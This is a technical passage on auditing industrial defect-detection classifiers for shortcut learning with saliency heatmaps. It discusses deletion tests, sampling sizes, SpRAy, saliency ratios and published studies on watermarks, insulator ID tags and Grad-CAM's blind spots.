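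Removing negative values from a heatmap can hide a dangerous shortcut. Suppose a plant puts an "inspected" sticker on sound parts before photographing them. The sticker counts against "defective", so Grad-CAM for "defective" leaves it blank, even though a defective part with a sticker might pass. The sticker can show up in the heatmap for "good", or in one computed with negated gradients, which Selvaraju and colleagues suggest for finding regions that count against a class. Standard Grad-CAM removes negative values because this helps locate objects. When they used heatmaps to draw boxes around objects, it lowered the error rate from 75% to 60%. But an audit has a different aim, and negative values may even fall on the defect itself. In a network for diabetic eye disease, Sundararajan and colleagues found positive values around the edges of lesions and negative values inside them.

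The colour scale matters just as much. Many programs divide each heatmap by its own maximum, so every image has a bright red spot, whether the largest raw value is 1.6 or 0.016. A common scale for all images shows which heatmaps are strong, but the weak ones may look empty, so the raw values are worth saving. Nonlinear scaling can also mislead. Domeniconi and colleagues raised all of a heatmap's values to the power of one eighth. This keeps the pixels in the same order, but a pixel at a tenth of the maximum then appears at 75% of it, and a compact spot turns into a broad glow.

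### The deletion and insertion tests

Selvaraju and colleagues compared Grad-CAM with occlusion on 2,510 photographs and found a rank correlation of 0.25, where 1 is perfect agreement. Three other methods scored between 0.17 and 0.22. Because the methods' results differ this much, an auditor needs a way to measure faithfulness, meaning how well a heatmap identifies the pixels that change the output when altered.

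The deletion test of Petsiuk and colleagues removes pixels from the image, most salient first, and records the probability of the class after each step. The deletion score is the area under the curve (AUC) of this probability plotted against the fraction of pixels removed. If the heatmap is faithful, the probability drops early and the area is small. The insertion test starts from a blank or blurred image and adds the pixels back in the same order, so a faithful heatmap gives a large area.

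Suppose the "defective" probability for a stamped housing is 0.97 with the stamp and 0.05 without it, whatever else is in the image. If a heatmap ranks the stamp's pixels first, they are deleted within the first 2% of the deletions and the deletion AUC is about 0.07, compared with about 0.95 if it ranks them last. Lower is better, so the heatmap that highlights the stamp scores well, although a person might reject it for missing the crack. Domeniconi and colleagues make this point with X-rays in which a small cross accompanies every tumour, where a correct heatmap is bound to look wrong if the model relies on the cross.

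The test creates images unlike any the model has seen, and Sundararajan and colleagues warn that the score may drop for this reason alone. The result therefore depends on what replaces the deleted pixels. Petsiuk and colleagues used a constant value for deletion, because a good classifier can often reconstruct a small blurred region from its surroundings. For insertion they started from a blurred image, because a sharp-edged region on an empty background can look like an object. Some related measures can also give a meaningless heatmap a good score. Domeniconi and colleagues tested a heatmap with the value 0.5 almost everywhere, and it did about as well as real heatmaps on a common measure called Average Drop. Removing pixels in random order gives a baseline that any useful heatmap should beat.

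### The wafer-map audit

Jia and colleagues applied the deletion test to the wafer maps of WM-811K. They used the 172,950 maps that people had labelled with one of nine classes, and trained four networks three times each. Two were convolutional networks, DenseNet121 and ResNet18 with added attention modules, and two were transformers, ViT-Tiny and Swin-Tiny. Jia and colleagues used attention rollout for ViT-Tiny because it has a classification token, and Grad-CAM for the other three because they keep a spatial grid. Swin-Tiny's last grid was only 2 by 2 cells.

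The deletion scores come from 594 maps per network. With deleted pixels set to zero, ViT-Tiny with rollout had a deletion AUC of 0.211, against 0.432 for Swin-Tiny, 0.495 for ResNet18 and 0.525 for DenseNet121. Yet ViT-Tiny was the weakest classifier, with a balanced accuracy of 80% against 90% for the two convolutional networks. The further checks used one training run and 198 maps per network:

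| Deletion AUC (lower is better) | Own method, zeros | Random order, zeros | RISE, zeros | Own method, blur |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ViT-Tiny, rollout | 0.221 | 0.480 | 0.093 | 0.693 |
| Swin-Tiny, Grad-CAM | 0.440 | 0.475 | 0.096 | 0.700 |
| ResNet18, Grad-CAM | 0.486 | 0.498 | 0.091 | 0.559 |
| DenseNet121, Grad-CAM | 0.544 | 0.508 | 0.130 | 0.681 |

For the two convolutional networks, Grad-CAM's pixel ranking did no better than a random order. Removing the top 10% of pixels lowered ResNet18's confidence by only 0.05, compared with 0.49 for ViT-Tiny. ResNet18's heatmaps had nearly the same blob in the upper left corner for all nine classes, which an auditor could easily have mistaken for evidence of a mark there.

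The heatmap method was mainly at fault. RISE found influential pixels in all four networks, with deletion AUCs of about 0.1. When Jia and colleagues applied Grad-CAM to ViT-Tiny, the deletion AUC was 0.492, close to random, although rollout had worked well on the same model. However, RISE has an advantage in this comparison because it hides pixels by darkening them towards zero, as the deletion test does.

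When Jia and colleagues blurred the deleted pixels instead of setting them to zero, the two convolutional networks moved ahead of the two transformers. They call this a reversal, though the order within each pair stayed the same. Zero means background on a wafer map, so setting a pixel to zero erases the record of a failed chip, while a blur may leave enough of a compact cluster for the model to recognise. Zeros are therefore the better choice for wafer maps, but not necessarily for photographs.

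Jia and colleagues also tested the methods on MVTec AD, a collection of 5,354 product photographs, using networks trained to separate good items from defective ones. On 200 defective images, Grad-CAM this time beat RISE for all three networks with a spatial grid (0.413 to 0.886 on ResNet18, for example). It still did so when RISE used finer masks. Jia and colleagues trained each network only once, starting from ImageNet weights, and suggest that this pretraining may explain the difference.

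The black fill may also be a cause. On DenseNet121, RISE had a deletion AUC of 0.938 and an insertion AUC of 0.937, so the model's confidence stayed high almost regardless of which pixels were present. Black patches on a product may look like damage, in which case deleting the real defect would hardly lower the "defective" score. Jia and colleagues did not try another fill on these photographs.

### What to compute and report

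The saliency method should match how the model produces its prediction. Jia and colleagues recommend Grad-CAM on the last spatial layer for networks that keep a spatial grid, including Swin-Tiny, and attention rollout for transformers with a classification token. This is a sensible starting point, but a matching method can still fail, as it did on the wafer maps, so the auditor should also run a deletion test and compare the result with deletion in random order.

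A model-agnostic method such as RISE provides a second saliency map to compare with Grad-CAM's. Running it on all 2,000 held-out housing images with 4,000 masks each would take 8 million model runs, so a sample of a few dozen images from each group is more realistic. If the two maps disagree, neither is necessarily right, because RISE did better on the wafer maps and mostly worse on the product photographs.

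Any deletion score should come with a description of what replaced the deleted pixels. For photographs of parts, it makes sense to use at least two fills, such as a constant grey and a patch of normal surface, and to check how the model classifies a blank image. If it classifies the blank image as defective, a high deletion AUC for "defective" is weak evidence about the heatmap. If Grad-CAM clearly beats the random order with both fills, it is a reasonable choice, since it takes little enough compute to run on thousands of production images.

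## Reading overlays across many production images

If an auditor checks only a handful of heatmaps, a mark from one lot or station may be missing from all of the images. The auditor therefore has to choose images deliberately and then summarise hundreds of heatmaps in numbers.

### Which images to sample

The curated test set usually comes from the same collection as the training images, so the sample should also include recent production images. The plant may have changed a lamp, a label or the export software since the collection ended. Production images usually have no annotations, but a saliency method needs only the image and the model.

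The sample needs to include correct predictions as well as errors, because a model can use a shortcut without making errors that reveal it. In the housing example, the errors would reveal the stamp, since 18 of the model's roughly 60 errors on the 2,000 held-out images are stamped good housings. But if inspectors had never sent a good housing to the review station, every stamped housing would be defective. The model would classify all of them correctly, and none of its errors would have a stamp.

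Confident predictions matter too, because a classifier can be confident while relying on a shortcut. *RobustDefect-LLM* describes a workflow that sends a prediction to human review if its confidence is below 0.90 or if the top two classes are less than 0.10 apart. A housing classifier that relied on the stamp alone would give stamped images a 0.91 probability of being defective and unstamped images a 0.989 probability of being good, so the workflow would not send any of them to a reviewer.

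On a line with 1% defective parts, 149 random images would show only one or two defective parts, so it is better to draw a separate random sample for each station and each class the model can predict. Each sample should also span many days, because 149 consecutive images from one shift probably all have the mark or all lack it.

### How many images

If a mark appears on a fraction $q$ of the images, a random sample of $n$ images contains it at least once with probability $1-(1-q)^n$. For a mark on 2% of images and a 95% chance of seeing it,

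$$n\ge\frac{\ln 0.05}{\ln 0.98}=148.3,$$

so the auditor needs 149 images. A single hot stamp is easy to dismiss as noise, so it is safer to aim for at least three:

| Share of images with the mark | Images for a 95% chance of one or more | Images for a 95% chance of three or more |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 29 | 61 |
| 5% | 59 | 124 |
| 2% | 149 | 313 |
| 1% | 299 | 628 |

These numbers apply to each separately sampled group and assume that the heatmap highlights the mark every time. *Aggregating Local Saliency Maps for Semi-Global Explainable Image Classification* (Hinns and Martens, 2025) cautions that heatmaps may not reveal a shortcut in every image, even when the model uses it consistently. If the heatmap highlights only half of the marks, the auditor needs the sample size for 1% to find a mark on 2% of images. If heatmaps highlight every mark and 149 of them show nothing suspicious, the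 auditor can conclude that a mark is probably on fewer than 2% of images, but not that there is none.

### Average maps from a fixed camera

When a fixed camera photographs every part in the same position, each pixel always shows the same place on the part or fixture, so the auditor can average the heatmaps for each class pixel by pixel. An export watermark would appear as a compact hot spot in the "defective" average, while scratches in varying places would average out to a faint, diffuse area. If the parts rotate or shift, the auditor has to align the heatmaps first.

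Averaging saliency maps across images hides rare marks, because a mark highlighted in only 2% of the images keeps just 2% of its strength in the average. A map of each pixel's 99th percentile would preserve the mark, because those images have the top 2% of values at that spot.

Another option is to count how often the hottest point of the heatmap falls in a given region. *Introduction to Computer Vision* (2026) demonstrates this on a network that learned to associate a planted white square in the corner with the label "automobile". On images with the square, the peak fell inside its 5 by 5 pixels in 96% of plain saliency maps and 100% of Grad-CAM maps. On clean images, the peak fell in the same area in 56% of plain maps and 92% of Grad-CAM maps.

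The textbook concludes that Grad-CAM is the more trustworthy detector when the mark isn't visible. That is generous to Grad-CAM, because the corner may also be hot for reasons unrelated to any mark. In the wafer-map audit by Jia and colleagues, for example, ResNet18's hot corner appeared for every class. DenseNet121's heatmaps look even more like evidence of a shortcut. They were hot in one quadrant of the wafer, which depended on the class, and the heat within it didn't follow the shape of the defect. Averaging the maps for each class would make it look as if each class had its own mark.

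As safeguards, an auditor can run the deletion test before averaging the heatmaps and compare heatmaps from images with and without the suspected mark. If the corner is equally hot in both groups, the heatmaps don't show that the mark is responsible.

### Overlap with annotated defects

Dong and colleagues note that inspection studies mostly use these heatmaps for after-the-fact analysis, visual checks of defect regions and generating rough training labels. If someone has outlined the defects, the visual check can be quantified, for example as the share of total saliency inside the outline. *Explaining Defect Detection with Saliency Maps* proposes a metric for how meaningful heatmaps are, using images of steel with segmented defects.

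Thin defects need a tolerance when their outlines are compared with the heatmap. If a scratch 300 pixels long and 2 wide lies in three neighbouring cells of the housing classifier's 7 by 7 grid, and exactly those cells are hot, the scratch covers only about 1% of the hot area, even though the heatmap could hardly be better at that resolution. Widening the outline by about one grid cell before measuring makes the comparison fairer.

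The overlap scores for individual images are more useful than their average. An auditor can take the defective images that the model classified correctly and sort them by overlap, lowest first. A correct prediction with almost no saliency near the defect is a possible Clever Hans case. High overlap is only weak evidence that the model relies on the defect itself, because saliency on a chalk ring around the defect would also fall inside the widened outline.

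### The saliency ratio

Once a region looks suspicious, the saliency ratio measures how much it stands out. It is the region's share of the total saliency divided by its share of the image area. For a region $A$ in an image of $N$ pixels, where pixel $p$ has saliency $s_p$,

$$R_A=\frac{\sum_{p\in A}s_p\,\big/\sum_{p}s_p}{|A|/N}.$$

A ratio of 1 means that the region's share of the saliency equals its share of the image area. In Group 8's *Explainable & Auditable Alloy Defect Detection*, a course project on steel images, a planted batch stamp covered 1.2% of the pixels but received 24.9% of the saliency, a ratio of 21.

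The ratio also equals the mean saliency of the region's pixels divided by the mean over the whole image. Lapuschkin and colleagues used this form, as "relative relevance", to track a network as it learned the video game Breakout. The ball, the paddle and the tunnels at the edge of the wall gained and lost relevance at different stages of training.

The largest possible ratio depends on the size of the region. The housing stamp covers 2% of the image, so its ratio can't exceed 50. With Grad-CAM the ratio stays well below that, because the enlarged heatmap spills beyond the stamp. Even if the two grid cells over the stamp are equally hot and all others are cold, only about 48% of the saliency lies on the stamp, for a ratio of 24. It therefore makes little sense to compare the ratios of a small tag and a large label, or ratios from Grad-CAM and a pixel-level method.

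Averaging the ratio over all images has the same weakness as the average map. If the stamp has a ratio of 24 on 2% of the images and the same corner has a ratio of 1 on the rest, the mean is only 1.46. The auditor should report the mean and also list the images with the highest ratios.

*Global Saliency* (2019) introduced a closely related measure for checking whether a model relies on a known artefact. The measure takes the mean saliency inside the artefact in each image and combines these means over a validation set. For saliency methods whose values don't add up to the model's output, the paper recommends normalising the values first, within each image or across the dataset. It also offers a rank-based version, the share of the most salient pixels that lie inside the artefact, which is useful when a few extreme values dominate the heatmap. But any measure that normalises each image separately,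 including the saliency ratio, gives a faint heatmap as much weight as a strong one, so the raw totals are worth keeping.

Hinns and Martens object that a raw mean is hard to interpret alone, since a value of 15 might be high for one method and low for another. The saliency ratio solves part of this problem, but it still has to be compared with the ratios of other regions. For the housing stamp, these would be the same corner on unstamped images, the other three corners, and the outlined defects. A ratio of 17 for the stamp is alarming if the same corner without a stamp has 1.2 and the cracks have 3, but much less alarming if that corner has 15.

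### Grouping heatmaps with SpRAy

The saliency ratio requires someone to suspect a region. Spectral Relevance Analysis (SpRAy), which Lapuschkin and colleagues introduced with their work on the horse watermark, looks for patterns without being given a region. It groups similar heatmaps so that a person can examine a few groups instead of thousands of images. It has four steps:

1. Compute a heatmap for every image of a class. Lapuschkin and colleagues used LRP.
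2. Shrink the heatmaps to the same small size, which speeds up the analysis and makes it statistically easier.
3. Apply spectral clustering. The program links each heatmap to the ones most similar to it, and looks for groups with many links inside and few to the outside.
4. Decide how many groups there are from the eigenvalues of a matrix that describes the links. If the heatmaps fell into $k$ completely separate groups, exactly $k$ eigenvalues would be zero. Real groups have some links between them, so the first few eigenvalues are merely small, and a large jump to the next one (an eigengap) suggests where to stop.

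An auditor then looks at examples from each group. In the housing example, the "defective" heatmaps would probably form one group with heat in a corner and a looser group with heat on the metal. The model can make identical predictions for images in both groups, so comparing its outputs wouldn't separate them.

Lapuschkin and colleagues inspected heatmaps for all 20 classes of the photograph collection by hand and did not notice that their deep network used the padding strips to recognise aeroplanes. The large eigengaps that SpRAy found for the aeroplane class later led them to it.

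Hinns and Martens criticise SpRAy for grouping heatmaps by position rather than meaning. A watermark that appears in different corners would produce several groups, none of them labelled "watermark". The horse tag did end up in two groups. This matters less for software stamps under a fixed camera, because they stay in the same place, but stickers placed by hand can still be split across groups because their position varies.

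SpRAy also needs enough images for the heatmaps of a rare mark to form a group. A mark on 2% of the images gives about three heatmaps in a sample of 149, which is too few, and 100 in a sample of 5,000. Since a person looks only at the groups, the larger sample mostly adds computing time.

### Segment attribution tables

Segment attribution tables, which Hinns and Martens introduced, summarise heatmaps by named parts of the image. A segmentation model outlines each part, such as "eyes", "mane" or "watermark". The table then has one row for each part, with the mean saliency of its pixels. For part $i$ with $Z_i$ pixels,

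$$\bar a_i=\frac{1}{Z_i}\sum_{p\in i}s_p.$$

If the method produces negative values, the values within each part are averaged before the absolute value is taken, so opposite signs cancel. The parts are also ranked within each image, which makes images with strong and weak heatmaps easier to compare. Because the rows have names, watermarks in different corners are counted in the same row.

Hinns and Martens tested the tables with planted watermarks. Using photographs of horses and zebras, they put watermarks with varying text in a random corner of some of the zebra images. They trained networks with different shares of watermarked zebras and computed the tables on test images that all had a watermark. The watermark's influence was clear once about 15% of the zebra training images had one. Accuracy on clean and watermarked test images stayed fairly stable until about 25%. At the highest share,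 the network used only the watermark. It classified every watermarked image correctly and every clean image as a horse, so its accuracy on clean images was 50%.

The gap between 15% and 25% is the main argument for the method, since heatmaps revealed the shortcut before testing with and without the mark showed much change. But the experiment made the auditor's job easier, because every test image had a watermark and Hinns and Martens had put "watermark" on the list of twelve parts for the segmentation model to find. They criticise the measure in *Global Saliency* because it can't find patterns that nobody has thought of, and a fixed list of parts has much the same problem.

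When few images in a production sample contain marks, the result depends heavily on how the tables are combined. Relative aggregation averages each part's saliency over only the images that contain it. Absolute aggregation counts the part as zero wherever it is missing. In one of the paper's tables, the watermark had a relative average of 0.0135, the mane 0.0051 and the hooves 0.0013. If only 2% of the images had the watermark, its absolute average would be 0.00027, far below the hooves. An auditor looking for rare marks should use relative aggregation and state how many images contain each part.

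Hinns and Martens also compared two networks that recognise actions in photographs. One was trained only on photographs that strongly linked each action to a setting, such as climbing to rock walls, and the other was also trained on some from different settings. The second network gave more weight to the person and generally less to the setting. A plant could similarly compare its current model with one trained on images from a single station.

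Segmentation models may not recognise "casting skin" or "clamp". If the camera is fixed, the auditor can instead draw the regions by hand once (the four corners, the fixture, the machined face, the label area) and use them for every image. Each region's saliency ratio is its mean saliency divided by the mean saliency of the whole image.

### The ID tag on a power-line insulator

The best industrial example of a heatmap highlighting a mark comes from power-line inspection. In *Automated processing of eXplainable Artificial Intelligence outputs in deep learning models*, Floreale, Baraldi and colleagues (2025) wanted to screen heatmaps automatically because maintenance staff can't examine one for every drone photograph. They considered SpRAy unsuitable because it was proposed for training images. Its clustering would work on any batch of heatmaps, but it doesn't give an immediate result for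 each new image.

The study used images of individual shells, the disc-shaped units of an insulator, cropped from a public collection of insulator photographs. There were 13,336 healthy shells, 2,564 with flashover damage (caused by an electrical discharge across the surface) and 1,204 broken ones. The images were padded with black to 256 by 256 pixels, and two convolutional networks, EfficientNet-B0 and MobileNetV3 Small, were trained on 70% of them. All shells from the same insulator were kept on the same side of the split.

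Both networks were about 91% accurate overall. Labelling every shell in the full collection as healthy would give 78% accuracy. EfficientNet-B0 found 74.2% of the flashover shells, and 76.6% of its flashover labels were correct.

For each shell that a network labelled as faulty, they computed a Grad-CAM map for the predicted class and passed it to an anomaly detector called Deep SAD. This second network turns a heatmap $y_i$ into ten numbers $\varphi(y_i)$ and measures their distance from a fixed centre $c$, $d_i=\lVert\varphi(y_i)-c\rVert$. Its training minimises

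$$\frac1T\Big[\sum_{\text{correct}}d_i^{2}+\eta\sum_{\text{misclassified}}d_i^{-2}\Big],$$

where $T$ is the number of heatmaps and $\eta$ gives extra weight to the rare misclassifications (10 for the EfficientNet-B0 heatmaps and 100 for the MobileNetV3 ones). Heatmaps of correctly classified images move towards the centre and those of misclassified images move away. A new heatmap beyond a threshold distance goes to a person. Training took five hours on one graphics card, and checking an image took 0.4 seconds on an ordinary processor.

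They repeated this for two networks and two faults, with five test folds each. The averages and standard deviations over the folds were:

| Network and predicted fault | Images sent to reviewers | Gain in accuracy, in points | Flagged images that were misclassified | Misclassified images that were flagged |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EfficientNet-B0, flashover | 19.3% ± 20.7 | 8.5 ± 8.1 | 48% | 33% |
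| EfficientNet-B0, broken | 11.1% ± 8.4 | 6.4 ± 6.5 | 56% | 24% |
| MobileNetV3, flashover | 14.7% ± 11.4 | 9.9 ± 8.5 | 64% | 33% |
| MobileNetV3, broken | 15.5% ± 9.7 | 7.3 ± 3.7 | 60% | 44% |

According to the study's text, accuracy rose by 6% to 12% and the screening found 24% to 50% of the misclassifications, but the results table supports only 6.4 to 9.9 points and 24% to 44%. The averages in the abstract, 8% more accuracy with 15% of the images reviewed, agree with the table. These gains require reviewers to correct every misclassified image they receive. The percentages also cover only shells that the network had labelled as flashover or broken. Damaged shells that it had labelled as healthy were not screened, so the method does not catch missed defects.

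In one test fold, EfficientNet-B0 labelled 49 shells as flashover, 33 of them correctly. For one of these 33, the heatmap highlighted the shell's ID tag, while strong reflections made the actual damage at the right barely visible. Floreale and colleagues describe this as a correct classification for the wrong reason, and their detector placed the heatmap far from the centre.

At 1.9, the threshold the researchers had chosen for this fold, the screening would not have sent the ID-tag image to a reviewer. It flagged only three images, all misclassified, and the ID-tag image was correctly classified. At 1.1, it flagged four misclassified images and one correctly classified image, which could be the ID-tag image or another whose heatmap covered nearly the whole picture. At 0.2, it flagged ten misclassified and ten correctly classified images. The abstract claims that the method successfully identifies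 shortcuts such as ID tags, but in this fold the researchers found the tag by examining the heatmaps, not through the screening.

The evidence that the network used the tag is also weak. Floreale and colleagues show one such image. They don't report erasing the tag and classifying the shell again, or say how many shells have tags or whether tags are more common on damaged ones. The network may have used the tag, or it may have used the faint damage and the heatmap may be inaccurate.

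A more general weakness of the design for finding shortcuts is that it treats the usual heatmap of a correctly classified image as normal. Floreale and colleagues left these heatmaps unlabelled because some might reflect shortcuts, but the training still pulls them all towards the centre. In the housing example, nine tenths of the defective images have a stamp, so a heatmap that highlights the stamped corner would be normal, and one that highlights a real crack might trigger the alarm. This screening can find an occasional shortcut, but an auditor needs average maps or saliency ratios to find a dominant one.

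### Other industrial cases

There seems to be no published factory case in which an inspection model relied on a watermark, date stamp or fixture, and none of the cases below involves a watermark. Lighting affected one prediction in the insulator study, where EfficientNet-B0 labelled a healthy shell as flashover partly because of sunlight reflections, but this was an ordinary error rather than a shortcut that produced correct answers.

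*Cognitive Visual Inspection Service for LCD Manufacturing Industry* (2021) describes the closest factory case, in which a temporary production fault can make one kind of defect common on one product. The defect then coincides with that product's background texture in images from that line and period, and a classifier trained on those images performs poorly after the plant repairs the fault. Splitting the data by date or averaging the saliency maps for each product might reveal such a link. *The Clever Hans Effect in Unsupervised Learning* reports a similar effect in anomaly detectors, but its inspection photographs come from a benchmark rather than a working factory.

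Sewer inspection software writes text onto the video, including codes for the defects that inspectors record. Before its release, *Sewer-ML* (2021), a collection of 1.3 million images, used a trained detector to find this text and blur it so that the images wouldn't reveal the defect labels. The paper concludes that leakage is not an issue because the detector found the text reliably. But if an extra line of text appears only when an inspector enters a defect code, the extra blur could still identify the defective images. Training a classifier on only the positions and shapes of the blurred areas would test this.

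### What people do with the heatmaps

A person still has to look at the selected heatmaps. The best evidence on how factory workers use them comes from an experiment at a Siemens electronics factory, reported in *Explainable AI improves task performance in human-AI collaboration* (Senoner, Schallmoser and colleagues, 2024). Each worker had 35 minutes to judge 200 product images, and the experiment collected 9,600 judgements in total. All the workers saw a reference image of a faultless product and a quality score from the model. A randomly chosen group also saw a heatmap showing where the model located the possible defect.

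| | Score only | Score and heatmap |
|---|---|---|
| Balanced accuracy | 88.6% | 96.3% |
| Defective products found | 82.0% | 93.0% |
| Correct predictions followed | 93.5% | 98.6% |
| Wrong predictions overruled | 86.4% | 96.9% |

The workers with heatmaps were no slower. However, the experiment tested whether heatmaps help people find defects, not shortcuts. Workers approved or rejected products and did not assess the model. The model alone had a balanced accuracy of 95.6%, so its heatmaps were probably useful most of the time. A worker who saw heat on a stamp could correctly approve the product without reporting what the heatmap showed.

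In a second experiment, Senoner and colleagues gave 113 radiologists chest X-rays with the same two kinds of support. Balanced accuracy was higher with heatmaps than without (83.8% versus 79.1%), but the radiologists overruled fewer of the model's wrong predictions (50.8% versus 57.7%). The second difference may be due to chance, but it fits a concern in *The benefits and costs of explainable artificial intelligence in visual quality control* (2023), which studied people inspecting images of chocolate moulds with a simulated AI. Research on visual cues suggests that people may rely on the highlighted area instead of examining the whole image, and so decide wrongly when the highlight is wrong.

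A reviewer in an audit can guard against this by marking the defect on the plain image before opening the heatmap. The review form should have a separate field for where the heat lies (on the defect, beside it, on a mark, or spread over the image), so a correct verdict on the part doesn't hide a suspicious heatmap.

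## When a heatmap misleads

A heatmap can highlight a mark, such as a stamp, that the model doesn't use, which leads the auditor to look for a shortcut that isn't there. It can also stay dark on a mark that the model does use, in which case a bad model may pass the audit. Researchers have produced both errors with planted marks, where they knew what each model had learned.

### The cat-and-dog watermark study

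In *Feature salience*, Clark, Oliveira and colleagues (2026) made three versions of a collection of 4,800 cat and 4,800 dog photographs. In the confounded version, 80% of the dog images and 20% of the cat images had a watermark, a translucent pale logo with a line of text, across the upper part. In the balanced version, half of the images of each animal had the watermark, so it carried no information about the class. The third version had no watermarks. They trained small convolutional networks on each version, using five random data splits and five random starting points per split, and tested every network on held-out images from all three versions.

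Their performance measure was the AUROC, the probability that a network ranks a random image of one class above a random image of the other. Guessing gives 50%, and perfect ranking gives 100%.

| AUROC (%) | Confounded test images | Balanced test images | Test images without watermarks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trained on confounded images | 92.3 | 79.0 | 86.3 |
| Trained on balanced images | 88.7 | 88.6 | 89.2 |
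| Trained without watermarks | 84.7 | 87.1 | 89.8 |

The confounded networks used the watermark, because their AUROC fell by 13 points once it no longer indicated the class. They had also learned something about the animals, because the watermark alone would give an AUROC of only 80% on the confounded images and 50% on the unmarked ones, well below what these networks achieved.

Clark and colleagues then made a watermarked copy of every unmarked test image and computed heatmaps for both versions. They used integrated gradients, two variants of LRP, Gradient SHAP (a relative of integrated gradients) and deconvolution, an older method that passes a signal backwards through the network. For each heatmap, they made all values positive and calculated the equivalent of the watermark's saliency ratio. For all three kinds of network, the ratio was around 2 on watermarked images and around 1 on the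 same images without the watermark. If heatmaps reflected what a network had learned, the ratio on watermarked images should have been much higher for the confounded networks than for the others.

The presence of the watermark explained 45% to 67% of the variation in the ratio (R²), depending on the method. The difference between confounded and balanced training explained only 2% to 3%. The confounded networks had slightly higher ratios on average with every method, but the difference was too small to recognise in a single network's heatmaps. The networks trained without any watermarks had the highest ratios.

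Clark and colleagues conclude that the heatmaps mostly reflected the visual prominence of the watermark, which was bright and had sharp edges. A simple edge-detection filter, which doesn't use the network, gave a similar pattern. They also repeated the experiment with inverted colour values, so that 0 was the brightest and 1 the darkest. The new networks performed as well as the old ones, but Gradient SHAP and one LRP variant now gave the watermarked area less saliency with the watermark than without it. Integrated gradients mostly showed the same drop, probably because a baseline of zeros leaves little saliency for pixels with values near zero. Deconvolution and the other LRP variant still highlighted the watermark.

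### Suppressors

A model can also use a mark without taking a shortcut, for example when the mark is a suppressor. A suppressor is a feature that carries no information about the label but helps the model correct another feature that does.

In another invented example, a grey card lies beside each housing. The metal reads 60 where it is sound and 40 where it is scratched, but the lamp randomly adds either 0 or 30 to the whole image. Sound metal then reads 60 or 90 and scratched metal 40 or 70, so no threshold on the metal alone separates them. The card reads 0 or 30, depending on the lamp, so subtracting its reading from the metal's gives 60 for every sound housing and 40 for every scratched one.

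The card is equally bright in images of good and defective housings, yet the best model has to use it. The model's score changes as much with the card's brightness as with the metal's, but in the opposite direction, so a heatmap of absolute gradients gives both the same saliency. That heatmap is faithful, because changing the card alone would change the output. But an engineer who tried to fix the model by making it ignore the card would make it worse.

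A translucent watermark can work similarly. Where it covers the dog, it changes the pixels the network needs, and the parts over plain background can help the network subtract it. Clark and colleagues point out that faithfulness tests favour methods that highlight suppressors, so a good deletion score doesn't show that a highlighted mark is a shortcut. Counting how often the mark appears with each label is more useful. If it is equally common on good and defective parts, its presence alone cannot predict the label.

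Suppression probably wasn't the main cause of the heat in the cat-and-dog study. It should have produced higher ratios in the balanced networks, which had watermarks to correct for, than in the networks trained without watermarks, but the balanced networks had lower ratios.

### How much weight the study can bear

The effect is probably in the same direction for many pixel-level heatmaps, but it may be larger or smaller in an inspection model. The watermark covered 12% of each image, six times the share that the housing stamp covers. Clark and colleagues used one small network design, photographs of pets, and each method's default settings. Grad-CAM was not among the five methods they tested.

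The study also took absolute values of the heatmaps, which hides whether the watermark counts for or against "dog". In a confounded network it should mostly count for "dog", while in a balanced network its effects might go either way and partly cancel. An auditor could keep this information by computing a signed heatmap for "defective", though these results don't show how much it would help.

Watermarks also affected the networks trained without them. Their AUROC fell from 89.8% on unmarked images to 87.1% when half the images had a watermark, so some of the heat on the watermarks probably reflected a real effect. The balanced networks are the cleaner comparison because their performance barely changed.

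The study shows that the heatmap from Lapuschkin and colleagues would have been weak evidence on its own. Their finding about the horse watermark still stands because they confirmed it by erasing and pasting the watermark.

An older experiment supports Clark and colleagues with models that demonstrably ignored the mark. Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2022), in *Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation*, planted a hospital tag, a stripe pattern or a background blur in one class of hand X-rays, knee X-rays and dog photographs. They counted a model as relying on a mark if adding it switched more than 85% of eligible images to that class, and as normal if no mark switched more than 10%. They then compared each heatmap of a tagged image with an ideal one that showed only the tag. The similarity score is close to 0 for unrelated images and 1 for identical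 ones:

| Similarity to a tag-only heatmap (relying model / normal model) | Hand X-rays | Knee X-rays | Dogs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain gradient | 0.65 / 0.56 | 0.51 / 0.42 | 0.71 / 0.76 |
| SmoothGrad | 0.66 / 0.53 | 0.49 / 0.48 | 0.76 / 0.73 |
| Integrated gradients | 0.67 / 0.46 | 0.47 / 0.41 | 0.79 / 0.77 |
| Guided backpropagation | 0.81 / 0.61 | 0.76 / 0.63 | 0.88 / 0.81 |

SmoothGrad averages gradient maps over noisy copies of the image, and guided backpropagation keeps only positive signals as it passes gradients back through the network. The heatmaps separated the two kinds of model to some extent on the hand X-rays, but hardly at all on the dog photographs. There, with the plain gradient, the normal model's heatmap looked more like the tag than the relying model's did.

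### Grad-CAM on regions the model cannot see

Adebayo and colleagues didn't test Grad-CAM either, but it can make the same kind of error. In *CAM-Based Methods Can See through Walls*, Taimeskhanov, Sicre and Garreau (2024) built a network that could not use the bottom of its images. They modified VGG16, which passes its last grid of features to a dense layer with a separate weight for every cell, and fixed the weights for the bottom 9 of the 14 rows at zero. Cells in the upper rows still draw on pixels further down, so only the bottom 24% of the image had no influence. The network still had the correct class among its top five guesses for 87.0% of the ImageNet validation images, compared with 90.4% without the restriction.

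The test images showed two animals of the same kind, one above the other, with the lower one in the part the model could not see. Taimeskhanov and colleagues measured the heat in that part as the square root of the sum of squared values, divided by the same quantity for the whole heatmap. The correct value was zero, but Grad-CAM averaged 22% to 23%, five of its variants averaged between 19% and 33%, and a sixth, EigenCAM, exceeded 50%.

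Grad-CAM's heatmap can mislead because the method averages the gradients over each feature map. Suppose a feature map has two cells and the score depends only on the upper one, with gradients of 1 and 0. Grad-CAM averages these to get a weight of 0.5 and applies it to both cells. If the upper cell has the value 1 and the lower cell 4, their saliencies are 0.5 and 2, so 80% of the heat lies on a cell that cannot affect the score.

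Taimeskhanov and colleagues also proved a lower limit on the expected heat in each cell for a simple untrained network. The limit rises with the pixel values under the cell, whether or not the network can use them. This resembles the bias toward bright marks in the cat-and-dog study, although the proof doesn't cover trained networks.

The last feature maps of a ResNet don't have this problem, so an auditor should check whether the inspection model averages its last feature maps, as ResNet does, or feeds them cell by cell into a dense layer. If it uses a dense layer, HiResCAM is worth trying because it multiplies each cell by its own gradient. HiResCAM put no heat in the unseen part of the test images.

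HiResCAM left 61% of the image dark, although all but 24% could influence the network's output. More than a third of the image could therefore affect the output but never show any heat. A stamp there might change the prediction while the overlay stayed blank at that spot.

### Marks that stay dark

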